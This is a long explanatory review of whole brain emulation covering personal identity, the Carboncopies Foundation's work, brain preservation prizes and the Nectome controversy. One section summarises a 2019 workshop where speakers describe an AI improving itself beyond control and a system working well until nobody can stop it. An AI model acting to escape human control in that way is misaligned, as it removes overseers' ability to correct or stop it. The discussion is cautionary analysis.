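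Gradual replacement is the easiest case for personal identity, because the woman never obviously dies and nobody else claims to be her. The main objection is that surgeons could also turn her into someone else a few cells at a time, so gradualness alone can't guarantee that she survives. Defenders can answer that gradual replacement keeps her memories and character the same throughout. That will satisfy someone who thinks a person is a continuing psychology, but not someone who thinks a person is a living animal.

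### Copying someone who stays alive

Now suppose that a scanner reads the woman's brain without harming it, and engineers run an emulation from the data. She gets up from the chair and goes home, while the emulation wakes in a simulated room with the same memories. Let $W$ be the woman before the scan, $C$ the woman who leaves the chair and $E$ the emulation. If both are the original person, then

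$$C = W \ \text{ and } \ E = W \ \Rightarrow\ C = E$$

But $C$ and $E$ are not the same person, since one can be frightened while the other is calm. At least one of the starting claims must be false, and it is very hard to deny that the woman who went home is the woman who sat down.

This matters for real proposals because synapse-level scanning destroys the brain. That leaves no living original with a rival claim to be her, but it doesn't change the emulation. If the emulation isn't her while she is alive, it's hard to see how her death could make it her.

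Parfit replies that what matters in survival is that someone will exist with the person's memories, intentions and character, connected to her by the right kind of cause, even if that someone isn't identical to her. One person can have this connection to two future people, although she can't be identical to both. On this view, the woman could regard a destructive scan as about as good as ordinary survival, even if the emulation isn't strictly her. A dying person may still feel that this ignores her wish to have next week's experiences herself. Parfit would say there is no deeper fact for her to worry about, but his critics doubt that.

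Carboncopies' researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions about identity too quickly. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) infer that an emulation preserves a person's identity because its data come from that person's brain. Engineers could make a thousand emulations from the same data, so the origin of the data can't be enough to preserve identity. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that philosophers dispute consciousness and identity, but leave those disputes outside their paper's scope.

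### Koene's case for the goal

On its early website, Carboncopies started from the premise that the mind is the most valuable part of a person, and treated it as information that is held in the brain and lost at death. People copy other valuable information, back it up and move it to better hardware, and the foundation argued that they should do the same with minds if they learn to read them. It called research on slowing ageing commendable, but thought copying was ultimately the better protection.

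The premise that a mind contains valuable information is the easiest to accept, since a person's knowledge and memories are also valuable to others. The conclusion that a backup protects *the person* depends on the claim about identity, which copying puts in doubt. Without that claim, a backup would resemble a very detailed, interactive autobiography. That might be worth having, but it would not give people who signed up to avoid death what they wanted.

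The case for substrate-independent minds also concerns the survival of the species. Carboncopies says civilisation is fragile because humanity developed in a niche specific to one time, environment and set of challenges. Humans need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures wherever they go. Koene told Vice that people would no longer need to live on Earth, and could take on scientific or artistic projects too long for a normal lifespan. The foundation also hopes for better memory, faster thought and new bodies, and imagines someone exploring the Great Barrier Reef while experiencing the far side of the moon. People living in such different conditions would be less likely to die out all at once.

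This argument requires emulated people to be conscious, or at least to have lives that matter, because a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would be a poor way for humanity to survive. It also requires them to face different dangers from biological people, though they needn't be the same people as anyone who lived before. Emulations wouldn't catch a virus that infects lungs, but they would depend on electricity, chip factories and secure software. Linssen and Koene describe a computer virus that tortures an emulated person until someone pays a ransom, and suspect that complete security may never be possible. If emulations relied on power stations and factories run by biological people, a disaster that destroyed this infrastructure would kill both groups. Koene's argument is therefore strongest for a distant future in which emulated people can maintain themselves, and gives much less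 reason to expect the first emulations to protect humanity.

### The foundation

Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist, studied electrical engineering at Delft and earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at McGill. The Brain Preservation Foundation credits him with proposing the term "whole brain emulation". He founded Carboncopies with the physicist Suzanne Gildert in May 2010, shortly after two years as head of neuroengineering at a private research institute in Spain. They used "Advancing Substrate-Independent Minds" as its mission statement in its first year and as the name of a workshop series. They planned for Carboncopies to maintain a roadmap, bring together researchers from different fields, and look for money and expertise for neglected problems, rather than run a laboratory.

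The donation site Every.org lists the organisation as *Carboncopies Foundation For Substrate Independent Minds Inc* and dates its nonprofit status to 2017. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, so gifts from American donors are tax-deductible. Carboncopies' *Meet Our Team* describes it as run entirely by volunteers. Many of them are students. Alexander McLin chairs the eight-member board, Koene is president and chief science officer, and the other members include Hayworth and the computer scientist Keith Wiley. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is one of the advisers.

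The foundation's income is much harder to establish. Carboncopies' *Transparency and Trust* promises rigorous financial oversight but gives no sums. Carboncopies' *Donate* lists one purchase, $857.14 in June 2024 for memory and processors in two servers. American charities that normally receive $50,000 a year or less can file a short electronic notice that doesn't state their income instead of a full tax return. If Carboncopies is one of these, no public filing would show how much it receives.

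The foundation says it has held more than 25 workshops, released more than 10 publications and engaged more than 150 volunteers. These figures do not measure whether its work has brought emulation closer. One of the workshops, in June 2019, reviewed the Oxford roadmap. The foundation also runs a journal club with the Brain Preservation Foundation on decoding memories.

### Testing a method on a brain whose workings are known

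Carboncopies' largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, addresses a basic problem with functionalization. If a laboratory scans a piece of mouse cortex and builds a model from the images, nobody can fully check the model, because nobody knows exactly what the tissue was computing. *The Brain Emulation Challenge* proposes testing the methods on artificial tissue first, because its makers know everything about it.

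The foundation's open-source software, BrainGenix, makes the tissue. It first simulates the growth of neurons and their branches, using an extended version of Netmorph, a program that Koene and colleagues published in 2009. BrainGenix then places synapses at some of the sites where branches come close enough to connect, adjusts the strength of each synapse, and trains the circuit to perform a particular task. It then simulates an experiment on the tissue, producing electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging with realistic noise. Contestants receive only these data and try to build a working model of the circuit.

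Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* describes practice circuits whose full design is public. The simplest has five principal neurons and two inhibitory ones, and computes "exclusive or", producing a spike when either of two input neurons fires alone but not when both fire together. The strengths of its synapses matter as well as the wiring. A contestant who traced every connection correctly but underestimated the inhibition could get a model that gives the right answer for each input alone but wrongly fires when both arrive. A larger circuit stores seven patterns of activity, one for each of seven positions in a T-shaped maze, and can reactivate them.

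Scoring depends mainly on whether the submitted model performs the hidden function. The platform also compares the model's wiring with the original and lists the changes that would make them match, so contestants can see which features their method misses. Other scores measure how similar the model's activity is to the original's. Later levels will gradually become more complex, much as computer vision researchers moved from images of single letters to cluttered scenes. The foundation hopes to repeat the effect of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures whose annual contest gave those researchers a common test.

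A method that fails on a simple artificial circuit with complete data is unlikely to work on real cortex. Success is weaker evidence, because the artificial tissue contains only the mechanisms that its makers put in. If they left out chemical signals that spread between cells, for example, a method could ignore those signals and still succeed. Carboncopies says it is almost certain that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are wrong or incomplete, and suggests treating the tissue as if it came from a newly discovered species. Google Research has already found that training its tracing software on artificial neurons reduced errors in brain reconstructions, but that tested how well the software recovered neurons' shapes, while the challenge is meant to test function.

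The challenge has been slow to launch. In a 2024 update, Carboncopies said it was a few months from a proper launch and hoped to find money for prizes. In its December 2025 newsletter, Carboncopies was still approaching the launch, and its home page, which carries news from 2026, lists launching the platform as an aim for the coming year. Thomas Liao, the volunteer who directs BrainGenix, built a high-performance version of the software's core as an undergraduate thesis. The thesis is impressive, but few people appear to be available for such a large project.

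The reasoning behind the challenge also conflicts with the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that the field mainly lacks good data. Carboncopies argues that the main bottleneck has moved from collecting data to building and validating models. But validating a model of real tissue requires recordings from living brains, which the foundation agrees are still difficult to make. The lack of these recordings probably explains much of the difficulty Carboncopies describes.

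### What should count as a faithful copy

An artificial circuit with a known task has a clear standard of success, and a person doesn't. Linssen and Koene define *fidelity* as the degree to which an emulation's characteristics correspond to those of the person it copies. The maker of an emulation has to choose a set of design decisions $d$, such as the number of compartments per neuron and the length of the time step, to get the highest fidelity $F$ for a cost $K$ within a budget $B$:

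$$\max_{d}\ F(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(d) \le B$$

There is no agreed way to measure $F$. Linssen and Koene propose two groups of tests. Network tests would compare firing rates, intervals between spikes, synchrony between neurons and responses to stimuli. Too long a time step, for instance, can make model neurons fire together when real ones wouldn't. Tests of the whole person would include standard psychological tests of attention, planning, movement and language, along with questions about private memories and professional skills. The emulation should match the person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

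Linssen and Koene accept that there is no standard set of tests for emulations, and that passing even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. A missed synapse might erase a memory that no examiner thought to ask about. Becoming an emulation would probably also change someone's wishes and personality, so they suggest testing soon after the transfer, before ordinary changes make the comparison harder. They also want legal minimum standards, because otherwise poorer people might have to accept emulations that leave them mentally impaired.

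A dispute in March 2026 showed why standards matter. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg announced that his company, Eon Systems, had connected Shiu's model of the fly brain to a simulated body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the share of predictions that held in Shiu's 2024 study, which tested the brain model without a body. Carboncopies pointed out in its reply, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), that the body already contained programmed routines for walking and grooming. The brain model worked more like a switch that selected a routine, and a random signal could have produced behaviour that looked like a fly's. The glowing neurons in the company's video came from a separate visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues.

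Carboncopies argued that the model's internal activity should match the animal's even when the fly is doing nothing in particular, and asked whether an upload would carry one individual's memories. The foundation sells this kind of expertise as due diligence for investors and journalists, so it has some interest in being the one to judge such claims. But its main objections concern how Eon built the demonstration, and anyone with the technical details can check them.

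The same standard creates a problem for the foundation's own challenge, which gives the most weight to whether a model performs the hidden task. A model could in principle perform the task with a different mechanism, which would make it a simulation and not an emulation. Low scores for wiring and activity would rule out such a model only if the organisers gave those scores enough weight.

### The 2019 workshop on AI safety

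Advocates of emulation have also asked whether it would make advanced AI more or less dangerous. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop that Carboncopies held on 16 March 2019. Koene opened by saying that an AI might pass some threshold and then improve itself too fast for anyone to control. Emulation might help humans keep up, he said, but a malicious person who was emulated first might gain enormous power, and brain research might reveal the insight that makes dangerous AI possible. He then put the question to three guests.

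Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, doubted that emulated people could keep pace with AI. He compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars. He also worried about emulations that were very capable but not quite human, because emulation could itself set off a runaway increase in capability if giving up some human qualities brought an advantage. In general, he advised keeping as many options open as possible and coordinating research.

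Sandberg pointed out that even a proof that building general AI is better than not building it wouldn't show that safe AI is easier to make than dangerous AI. He wanted the dangers to appear early, while AI systems are still manageable, and thought the worst case was a system that works well until nobody can stop it. He and Koene concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily speed up AI, because copying a brain depends more on understanding how neurons work than on understanding the algorithms they carry out.

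Goertzel was more concerned about existing AI, which he said people mostly use for selling, spying and killing. He wanted democratic control of the technology and more spending on medicine, education and science. Wiley doubted that majority rule would protect minorities. Goertzel also thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI, and expected engineered systems to work better.

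In Wiley's account, none of the three argued that emulation would make AI safe. Wiley sat on the foundation's board and had no obvious reason to play down such support. Carboncopies had earlier suggested that an AI with a human cognitive architecture might be easier to understand and more desirable, and later advocates expanded this suggestion into a case for funding.

### What advocacy has achieved

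Carboncopies has kept a small community together through years when few institutions took emulation seriously. Shiu and Lappalainen both spoke at its workshop in February 2025, alongside more cautious speakers such as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who argued that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard and may require new measurements of molecules. The foundation has helped supervise several doctoral dissertations, and Samuel Hosovsky, who founded a neurotechnology company, credits it with guiding his career.

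It is much harder to show that advocacy has sped up the science. Large laboratories, including Janelia and Princeton, produced the fly connectomes for their own reasons. The foundation has yet to launch its main technical project, and after 15 years others in the field still saw the role it was created to fill as open. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists a new organisation to coordinate roadmaps and conferences among the options for funders costing about $1 million or more.

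## The Brain Preservation Prize and what a preserved brain retains

Anyone alive today who hopes to be emulated will probably die before it is possible. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), a survey of neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of a first human emulation by about 2125. Some advocates therefore propose storing brains until someone can scan them. *Structural preservation* means keeping a brain's cells, their connections and as many of its molecules as possible where they were in life, so that a later scan could show how the living brain was built.

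Structural preservation, unlike cryonics, doesn't aim to bring the tissue back to life. Cryonics companies cool their clients after legal death, usually with chemicals that limit ice, and hope future medicine will repair and restart the same brain. A structurally preserved brain is only the material from which someone might later build an emulation, and philosophers would still disagree about whether the emulation was the same person.

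*Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) illustrates the plan with a story about a man with early Alzheimer's disease. He chooses to die by preservation in 2032, while most of his memories are intact, and wakes as an emulation in 2098. Hayworth expected scanning to account for part of the wait. He estimated that several thousand electron microscopes of the kind available in 2018 would need several years to image one human brain.

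### The prize and its test

Hayworth, who maps brains with electron microscopes, founded the Brain Preservation Foundation with John Smart and Jacob DiMare. In *The Brain Preservation Technology Prize*, a post on the Fight Aging! website, he wrote that showing that cryonics preserves the circuits behind memory and personality would require a systematic electron microscope survey of a whole brain. Cryonics organisations had not produced such a survey, so in June 2010 the foundation offered a cash prize.

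In its *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010), the foundation asked for a way to preserve an entire brain for more than 100 years with every nerve fibre and synapse intact and *traceable*. A fibre is traceable if someone can follow it through successive microscope images from its cell to the synapses it makes. A quarter of the prize money would go to the first team to preserve a mouse brain, or one of similar size, in a laboratory. The rest would go to the first team to preserve a large brain, such as a pig's, using surgery that a hospital could offer to patients, potentially for less than $20,000.

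The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000, and the purse grew to $106,940. The small-mammal winners received $26,735, according to Gizmodo, a quarter of the total. The large-mammal winners received about $80,000. The foundation had expected someone to win both stages within five years, but it took almost eight.

The judges were to cut each brain at one-millimetre intervals and photograph every exposed face (5 to 10 for a mouse, 30 to 50 for a pig) to look for cracks, holes and broken membranes. Tracing needs three-dimensional images, which take much longer to make, so the judges would collect those from at least three small blocks, each 10 micrometres or more on a side. A team had to pass with two brains, with a foundation representative observing the second. It also had to publish its method in a peer-reviewed journal, but it did not have to show that a stored brain still held a memory.

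### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company in California, first tried vitrifying brains without a chemical fixative. In a talk, *Verifiable brain preservation*, Hayworth called its technique probably the best that cryonics companies use. No ice formed, but the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* explains that the chemicals drew out so much water that the brain shrank to half its size and its fibres became virtually impossible to trace.

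Neuroscientists, by contrast, could fix a brain in minutes but had no proven way to keep a whole one intact for a century. Aurelia Song, a researcher at the company who was then publishing as Robert McIntyre, combined fixation with cryopreservation. She and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy described the resulting method, *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* (ASC), in *Cryobiology* in 2015. Eric Drexler had discussed the idea in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, but nobody had seriously tested it on a whole mammalian brain.

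The procedure begins with an unconscious animal whose blood is still circulating. The team connects its arteries to a pump and flushes out the blood so that clots can't block the small vessels.

Next they pump in glutaraldehyde, which links proteins to one another and to the cell's internal scaffolding. This kills the animal and, within minutes, stops almost all the chemical reactions by which dead tissue decays. After about an hour, the brain can sit at room temperature for days without significant change. The team delivers the glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels because it spreads slowly through solid tissue. If they soaked a large brain in it instead, the interior would start to decay before the glutaraldehyde arrived.

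The brain then has to absorb a *cryoprotectant*, a chemical that prevents ice from forming. The *blood–brain barrier*, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels, keeps most substances in the blood out of the tissue. If the cryoprotectant stays in the vessels, it draws water out of the brain by osmosis, and the brain shrivels. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, recalls that this was the hardest part, and that even very long pumping didn't solve it. The published recipe adds a small amount of detergent to the fixative, which makes the barrier leaky.

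The cryoprotectant is ethylene glycol, which is also used in car antifreeze. The team raises its concentration to 65% over several hours, because a sudden jump would pull water out of the cells faster than ethylene glycol could replace it. An unfixed brain would deteriorate during those hours near room temperature. Fixation prevents this, so the team can raise the concentration slowly enough to avoid most of the shrinkage that ruined the earlier attempt.

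At 65% ethylene glycol, no ice crystals form at any temperature. When the team cools the brain to −135 °C, the fluid inside it hardens into a glass, a solid whose molecules are as disordered as a liquid's. This process is called *vitrification*, and *Principles of Cryopreservation by Vitrification* (Fahy and Wowk, 2015) lists mechanical injury from ice among the harms it avoids. Cooling also keeps fats in place. Glutaraldehyde doesn't anchor them well, so they would eventually drift in a fixed brain at room temperature.

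To check the result, the team warms the brain, slices it and washes out the ethylene glycol, which returns the tissue to its freshly fixed state. They can then stain it with heavy metals and embed it in plastic like any other sample for electron microscopy. A future scanner could start from the same point. Nobody has stored a brain this way for 100 years, so the claim about long storage rests on how little molecules move in a glass and on tests in which Song and Fahy repeatedly cooled and rewarmed brains.

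### The rabbit and the pig

On 25 September 2015 Hayworth and Michael Shermer, a member of the foundation's advisory board, watched Song preserve a rabbit's brain, which was then stored overnight at −135 °C. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, Hayworth then made three-dimensional images of two sites in the cortex and one in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. His microscope used a beam of ions to shave off a layer a few nanometres thick, imaged the new surface with electrons, then repeated the cycle. He also took flat images of other regions, including the hippocampus. In February 2016 the foundation awarded the small-mammal prize to Song's team, which narrowly beat a group led by Shawn Mikula at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology. Mikula's method embeds a whole brain in plastic.

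Hayworth watched the pig brain being removed from cold storage, warmed and cut, and saw no sign of ice damage. He then imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen site in each of four slices. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes the synapses as equivalent to those in other glutaraldehyde-fixed brains used for mapping. The worst defects were abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who studies connectomes, traced neurons through the images with Hayworth, and they agreed that Song had won. The foundation announced the award in March 2018.

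Four sites are not many for an entire brain. If a fraction $p$ of the pig's brain had been badly preserved, the chance that four random sites would all look good is

$$(1-p)^4$$

If half the brain were damaged, the chance of missing it would be about 6%, so the judges would probably have noticed. If a tenth were damaged, the chance would be about 66%. Hayworth also imaged several other regions, which looked similar, and inspected the slices by eye, so a large failure is unlikely. A small one could have gone unnoticed, though this would have been less likely if the foundation had imaged the 30 to 50 faces it planned in 2010. The published pig images have pixels of 16 or 32 nanometres, while the original rules asked for better than 10, though those rules let the foundation change its protocol. The foundation had helped to fund the experiments that its president judged, but it partly made up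 for this by publishing the images, which anyone can download and try to trace.

Both animals were alive when the pumping began, but most people who want preservation will already be dead. Song later perfused the body of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after he died. She calls his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth didn't think the images from a well-perfused region were traceable. Nectome, the company Song co-founded to offer preservation to people, has since had to find ways to shorten the delay between death and perfusion.

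### From structure to memory

The judges found traceable wiring wherever they looked. Whether such a brain also keeps its memories is a separate question, but the foundation treated it as settled in 2010. It wrote in its prize rules that "the overwhelming consensus view" of scientists was that the essence of a person is written in the brain's wiring.

There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. In some heart and brain operations, surgeons cool patients and stop their blood flow for up to an hour. Electrical activity in the brain ceases, yet patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, adds that people whose hearts were stopped by cold, as happens to some avalanche victims, have recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memory is more fragile,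 and a preserved person would probably lose whatever they had been thinking about just before the procedure.

Experiments on worms go a little further. Researchers trained *C. elegans*, vitrified the animals without fixing them, thawed them and found that they still showed the learned behavior. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the researchers, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the experiment and that results from so small a nervous system may be weak evidence about mammals. The worms and the surgical patients revived with their molecules working, so nobody had to find or read their memories. A brain fixed with glutaraldehyde can't be revived, so its memories would be useful only if someone could find and read them.

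Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues review the evidence on where the brain stores memories. Drugs that block protein synthesis disrupt a memory when given during or shortly after training, but do not affect recall when given six or more days later, which suggests that a finished memory is a stable physical change. Since 2012 researchers have also used light to reactivate hippocampal neurons that they had tagged during an experience, making the animal recall it. Others have erased particular memories or created false ones. These experiments show that particular sets of neurons and synapses matter to particular memories. Hayworth adds that larger synapses tend to be stronger, so a modeller could estimate each synapse's strength from its size in the images.

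Other findings complicate this. *Dendritic spines*, the tiny bumps that receive most of a neuron's excitatory input, disappear from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and grow back in the same places on warming, so some other feature of the cell must record where they belong. Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, may store some of what they learn in their own ion channels rather than in the size of their synapses. Researchers have also proposed that memories could be stored through changes to the DNA's chemical tags, the insulation around nerve fibres or the mesh of molecules between cells. Several of these mechanisms could store the same memory at once, in which case losing one might not matter.

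### The survey of neuroscientists

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists. They emailed 305 people who had published on *engrams*, the physical traces of memories, and 4,125 whose abstracts had appeared at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the engram researchers $75 and the conference group $20 to answer 28 questions. Responses came from 33 engram researchers (12% of working addresses) and 279 conference participants (7%), and about three-quarters of the 312 finished the survey.

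Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths, rather than molecular detail. Fewer, about 46%, agreed that sufficiently advanced science could read at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an animal's whole brain, including its biomolecules. About 32% disagreed.

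When asked what else a reader might need, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of brain activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. The snapshot could still contain the memory even if reading it required such help, just as a page in an unknown script contains its message even if nobody can read it without other texts. But if the recordings had to come from the preserved animal and nobody had made any, the memory might be impossible to recover in practice.

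The survey also asked for probabilities, on the assumption that ASC had worked perfectly or that a complete map of the brain existed.

| What would be possible in theory | Activity recordings available | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from a brain preserved with ASC | Not specified | 41% |
| An emulation that reproduces the animal's memory behaviour | From other members of its species only | 40% |
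| An emulation that reproduces the animal's memory behaviour | From the same animal | 62% |

The last estimate doesn't help a human patient much, because no one can record most of the cells in a living human brain. The 40% estimate is closer to a patient's situation, but it still assumes flawless preservation.

Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people gave an estimate near the median of 41%. The median was 30% among engram researchers and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could easily be chance. Respondents' estimates closely tracked their guesses about what their colleagues would say, so many probably didn't realise how divided the field was.

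Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that such low response rates may have skewed the results. Their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so preservation enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves. All three researchers have ties to brain preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston argued for it in his book *The Future Loves You* (2024), Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and McKenzie co-wrote *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, which describes a related method. The questions seem fair, but the answers are opinions about an experiment that nobody has done.

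A majority thought that reading a memory would require at least some measurements of the types and locations of individual biomolecules. The prize's judges relied on electron microscopy, which shows very little of this chemistry.

### Lost molecules and unread memories

Critics of ASC point out that it stops brain activity and eliminates the differences in electric charge and ion concentration across cell membranes. Glutaraldehyde also bonds chemically with proteins. Some studies have found distortions in fixed tissue that don't occur in rapidly frozen tissue, though others found little difference. In some theories, memory depends on phosphate groups and other small chemical groups attached to proteins, and the prize didn't test whether these survive.

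Cryonics supporters who want the original brain to live again object to fixation because it rules that out. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Do We Need a Noncryogenic Brain Preservation Prize?* calls them "Reanimators", as distinct from "Uploaders", who would accept an emulation. The Reanimators' alternative, vitrifying the brain without fixative, still has trouble passing the prize's test. *Honey, I Shrunk the Brain*, a 2026 review of Fahy's recent work on rabbit brains, reports that synapses were visible but individual fibres couldn't be traced. Fahy's team could reverse some of the shrinkage, but not enough to see the fibres clearly.

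Hayworth replies that losing the brain's electrical activity does not matter much, because surgical patients recover their memories after such a loss. He argues that glutaraldehyde keeps the amino acid sequences of most proteins and their positions in the cell. Collman and colleagues supported this in 2015 by using fluorescent labels to locate many kinds of protein in glutaraldehyde-fixed brain tissue. If Purkinje cells do store memories in their ion channels, Hayworth says, a scanner would have to map the channels too, but the preserved brain would still contain them. He also expects small errors in estimating the channels to matter little, because neurons of the same type have similar channels and networks that store memories tend to tolerate noise.

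This answer is reasonable for proteins but less complete for the tags attached to them, because an amino acid sequence doesn't record whether a tag was present. It also depends on tools that don't exist. To label ion channels throughout a whole fixed brain, scientists would need labels that reach every cell and show up in an electron microscope. Hayworth calls this the most speculative part of his proposal up to that point. On the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF in the News* page, he calls revival "insanely difficult".

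Hayworth argues that preserved patients can wait. A brain at −135 °C hardly changes, so neuroscientists could take a century or more to learn how to read it. But waiting helps only if the procedure preserved the memories, which is disputed. Hayworth is convinced enough to recommend developing ASC into a medical procedure for terminally ill people, in a signed *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2018). His foundation was more cautious when it announced the award for a preserved pig brain in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*. It said that it did not yet support offering any preservation method to patients, because one laboratory success couldn't establish the quality control that human use would need.

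Aspirational Neuroscience, the foundation's sister organisation, has offered a prize for an experiment on the disputed step. *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, an article in the Preserving Hope newsletter, describes its Memory Decoding Challenge, which offers $100,000 to a team that recovers a memory of some complexity using only a fixed map of a brain's synapses. Success would show that at least one memory can be read from the wiring alone. Repeated failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be missing from the map, or the contestants might not yet know how to read it.

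## Nectome and the 2018 dispute over preserving brains for later uploading

Song founded Nectome in about 2016 with Michael McCanna, a former roommate who had also studied at MIT, to offer aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation to people. *Nectome: All That I Know* (Harms, 2026) is the fullest history of the company. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He visited Nectome in March 2026 and bought two of its discount cards, so he is sympathetic to the company. In early 2018 Song and McCanna joined Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and trains their founders for three months before they pitch to investors. Including Y Combinator's $120,000, Nectome had raised about $1 million.

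On 13 March 2018, the day the Brain Preservation Foundation announced its award for Song's pig brain, MIT Technology Review published *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*. Nectome planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump lethal embalming chemicals into their neck arteries while they were alive but under general anaesthetic. Song called the product "100 percent fatal" and compared the experience to physician-assisted suicide. The company had consulted lawyers about California's End of Life Option Act, which lets doctors help terminally ill patients die, and believed the service would be legal.

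Nectome was not yet selling the service, and nobody had shown that memories could be found in dead tissue. The company was testing demand with a waiting list that required a refundable $10,000 deposit. Twenty-five people had joined, including Sam Altman, then at Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, who said he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. The company's website read, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" While preparing their pitch, the founders changed their slogan from "We archive your mind" to "Committed to the goal of archiving your mind".

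Nectome had already tried the method on a human body. In February 2018, at a mortuary in Portland, Oregon, the team began preserving an elderly woman's brain two and a half hours after her death. Song called it one of the best-preserved brains ever, though the delay had damaged it. The team did not store the brain, but sliced it to examine under an electron microscope.

Nectome also had a grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which MIT Technology Review put at $960,000 and Quartz, in *MIT will terminate its contract with Nectome*, put at more than $915,000. About a third of the money went to Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, where researchers had invented expansion microscopy and wanted to combine it with Nectome's chemistry. The grant described a commercial opportunity in preserving brains for purposes such as drug research. The federal agency and the MIT laboratory were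 therefore supporting the chemistry behind the service Nectome hoped to sell to dying people, though neither was paying for the service itself.

### MIT's withdrawal

Live Science reported in *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'* that every expert it contacted found the plan ridiculous. On 3 April, Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that MIT had decided to end the subcontract.

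The MIT Media Lab said publicly that MIT had considered the scientific premises of Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public remarks. It gave two scientific reasons. Nobody knows which kinds of biomolecules must survive to preserve a person's memories, or therefore whether any method preserves enough. Nobody can directly measure or create consciousness either, so there is no way to tell whether a simulated brain would feel anything, however accurate it was. The Media Lab thought research might one day answer the first question, and noted that some people consider the second unsolvable. It described Boyden's project as basic research on mouse brain circuits, and said he had no financial, operational or contractual tie to the company.

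The Media Lab did not mention assisted dying. *Mind uploading company will kill you* (2018), a post on the blog NeuroDojo, quotes the journalist Antonio Regalado, who pointed out that the lab had not strongly repudiated Nectome or raised the problem of encouraging suicide.

Sten Linnarsson, a neuroscientist at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, said that MIT had lent Nectome credibility and so made it more likely that "some people actually kill themselves to donate their brains". The Genetic Literacy Project reprinted his remarks in *MIT Media Lab halts relationship with startup Nectome* (2018). He assumed that people who can't judge the neuroscience will take a partnership with MIT as a sign that the idea is sound, and that some will act on it. The MIT laboratory's own work was ordinary neuroscience, and better maps of mouse circuits could help research on brain disorders. But Boyden's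 group could study the chemistry without a partner that was taking deposits, so the partnership could be a mistake even if the research was worth doing.

Nectome replied in a conciliatory statement on its website, quoted in BBC News's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT*, that human brain preservation could greatly benefit humanity, but only if "developed in the light, with input from medical and neuroscience experts". The founders told Live Science that they did not plan to attempt the procedure soon. A year later, Song said that the waiting list consisted of just 30 "early supporters" of her research, and that Nectome had not promised or offered them anything, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* (2019). Her account is hard to reconcile with a $10,000 deposit for a place on the list.

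### An unproven promise

MIT said only that nobody knows whether uploading is possible, but Linnarsson called Nectome's basic proposition false and said that uploading "just can't happen". Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, wrote in 2015 of the "abjectly false hope" that transhumanists offer, and he thought it arrogant to leave future generations to look after stored brains. The case against selling preservation depends heavily on whether uploading is impossible or only uncertain, because a dying person can reasonably pay for a small chance of something but not for something impossible.

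Nectome's defenders appeal to informed consent. Boyden told MIT Technology Review that preserving information in the brain might be very useful, as long as the company was up-front about what is and isn't known. A dying customer who understands that the procedure may fail risks some money and perhaps a few weeks of life, and might gain much more. Song said a simulation of her would be close enough to be worth something to her. But customers can't give informed consent if the seller exaggerates, and they won't be alive to complain if the product fails. Song's remark in 2018 that "Product-market fit is people believing that it works" added to this concern.

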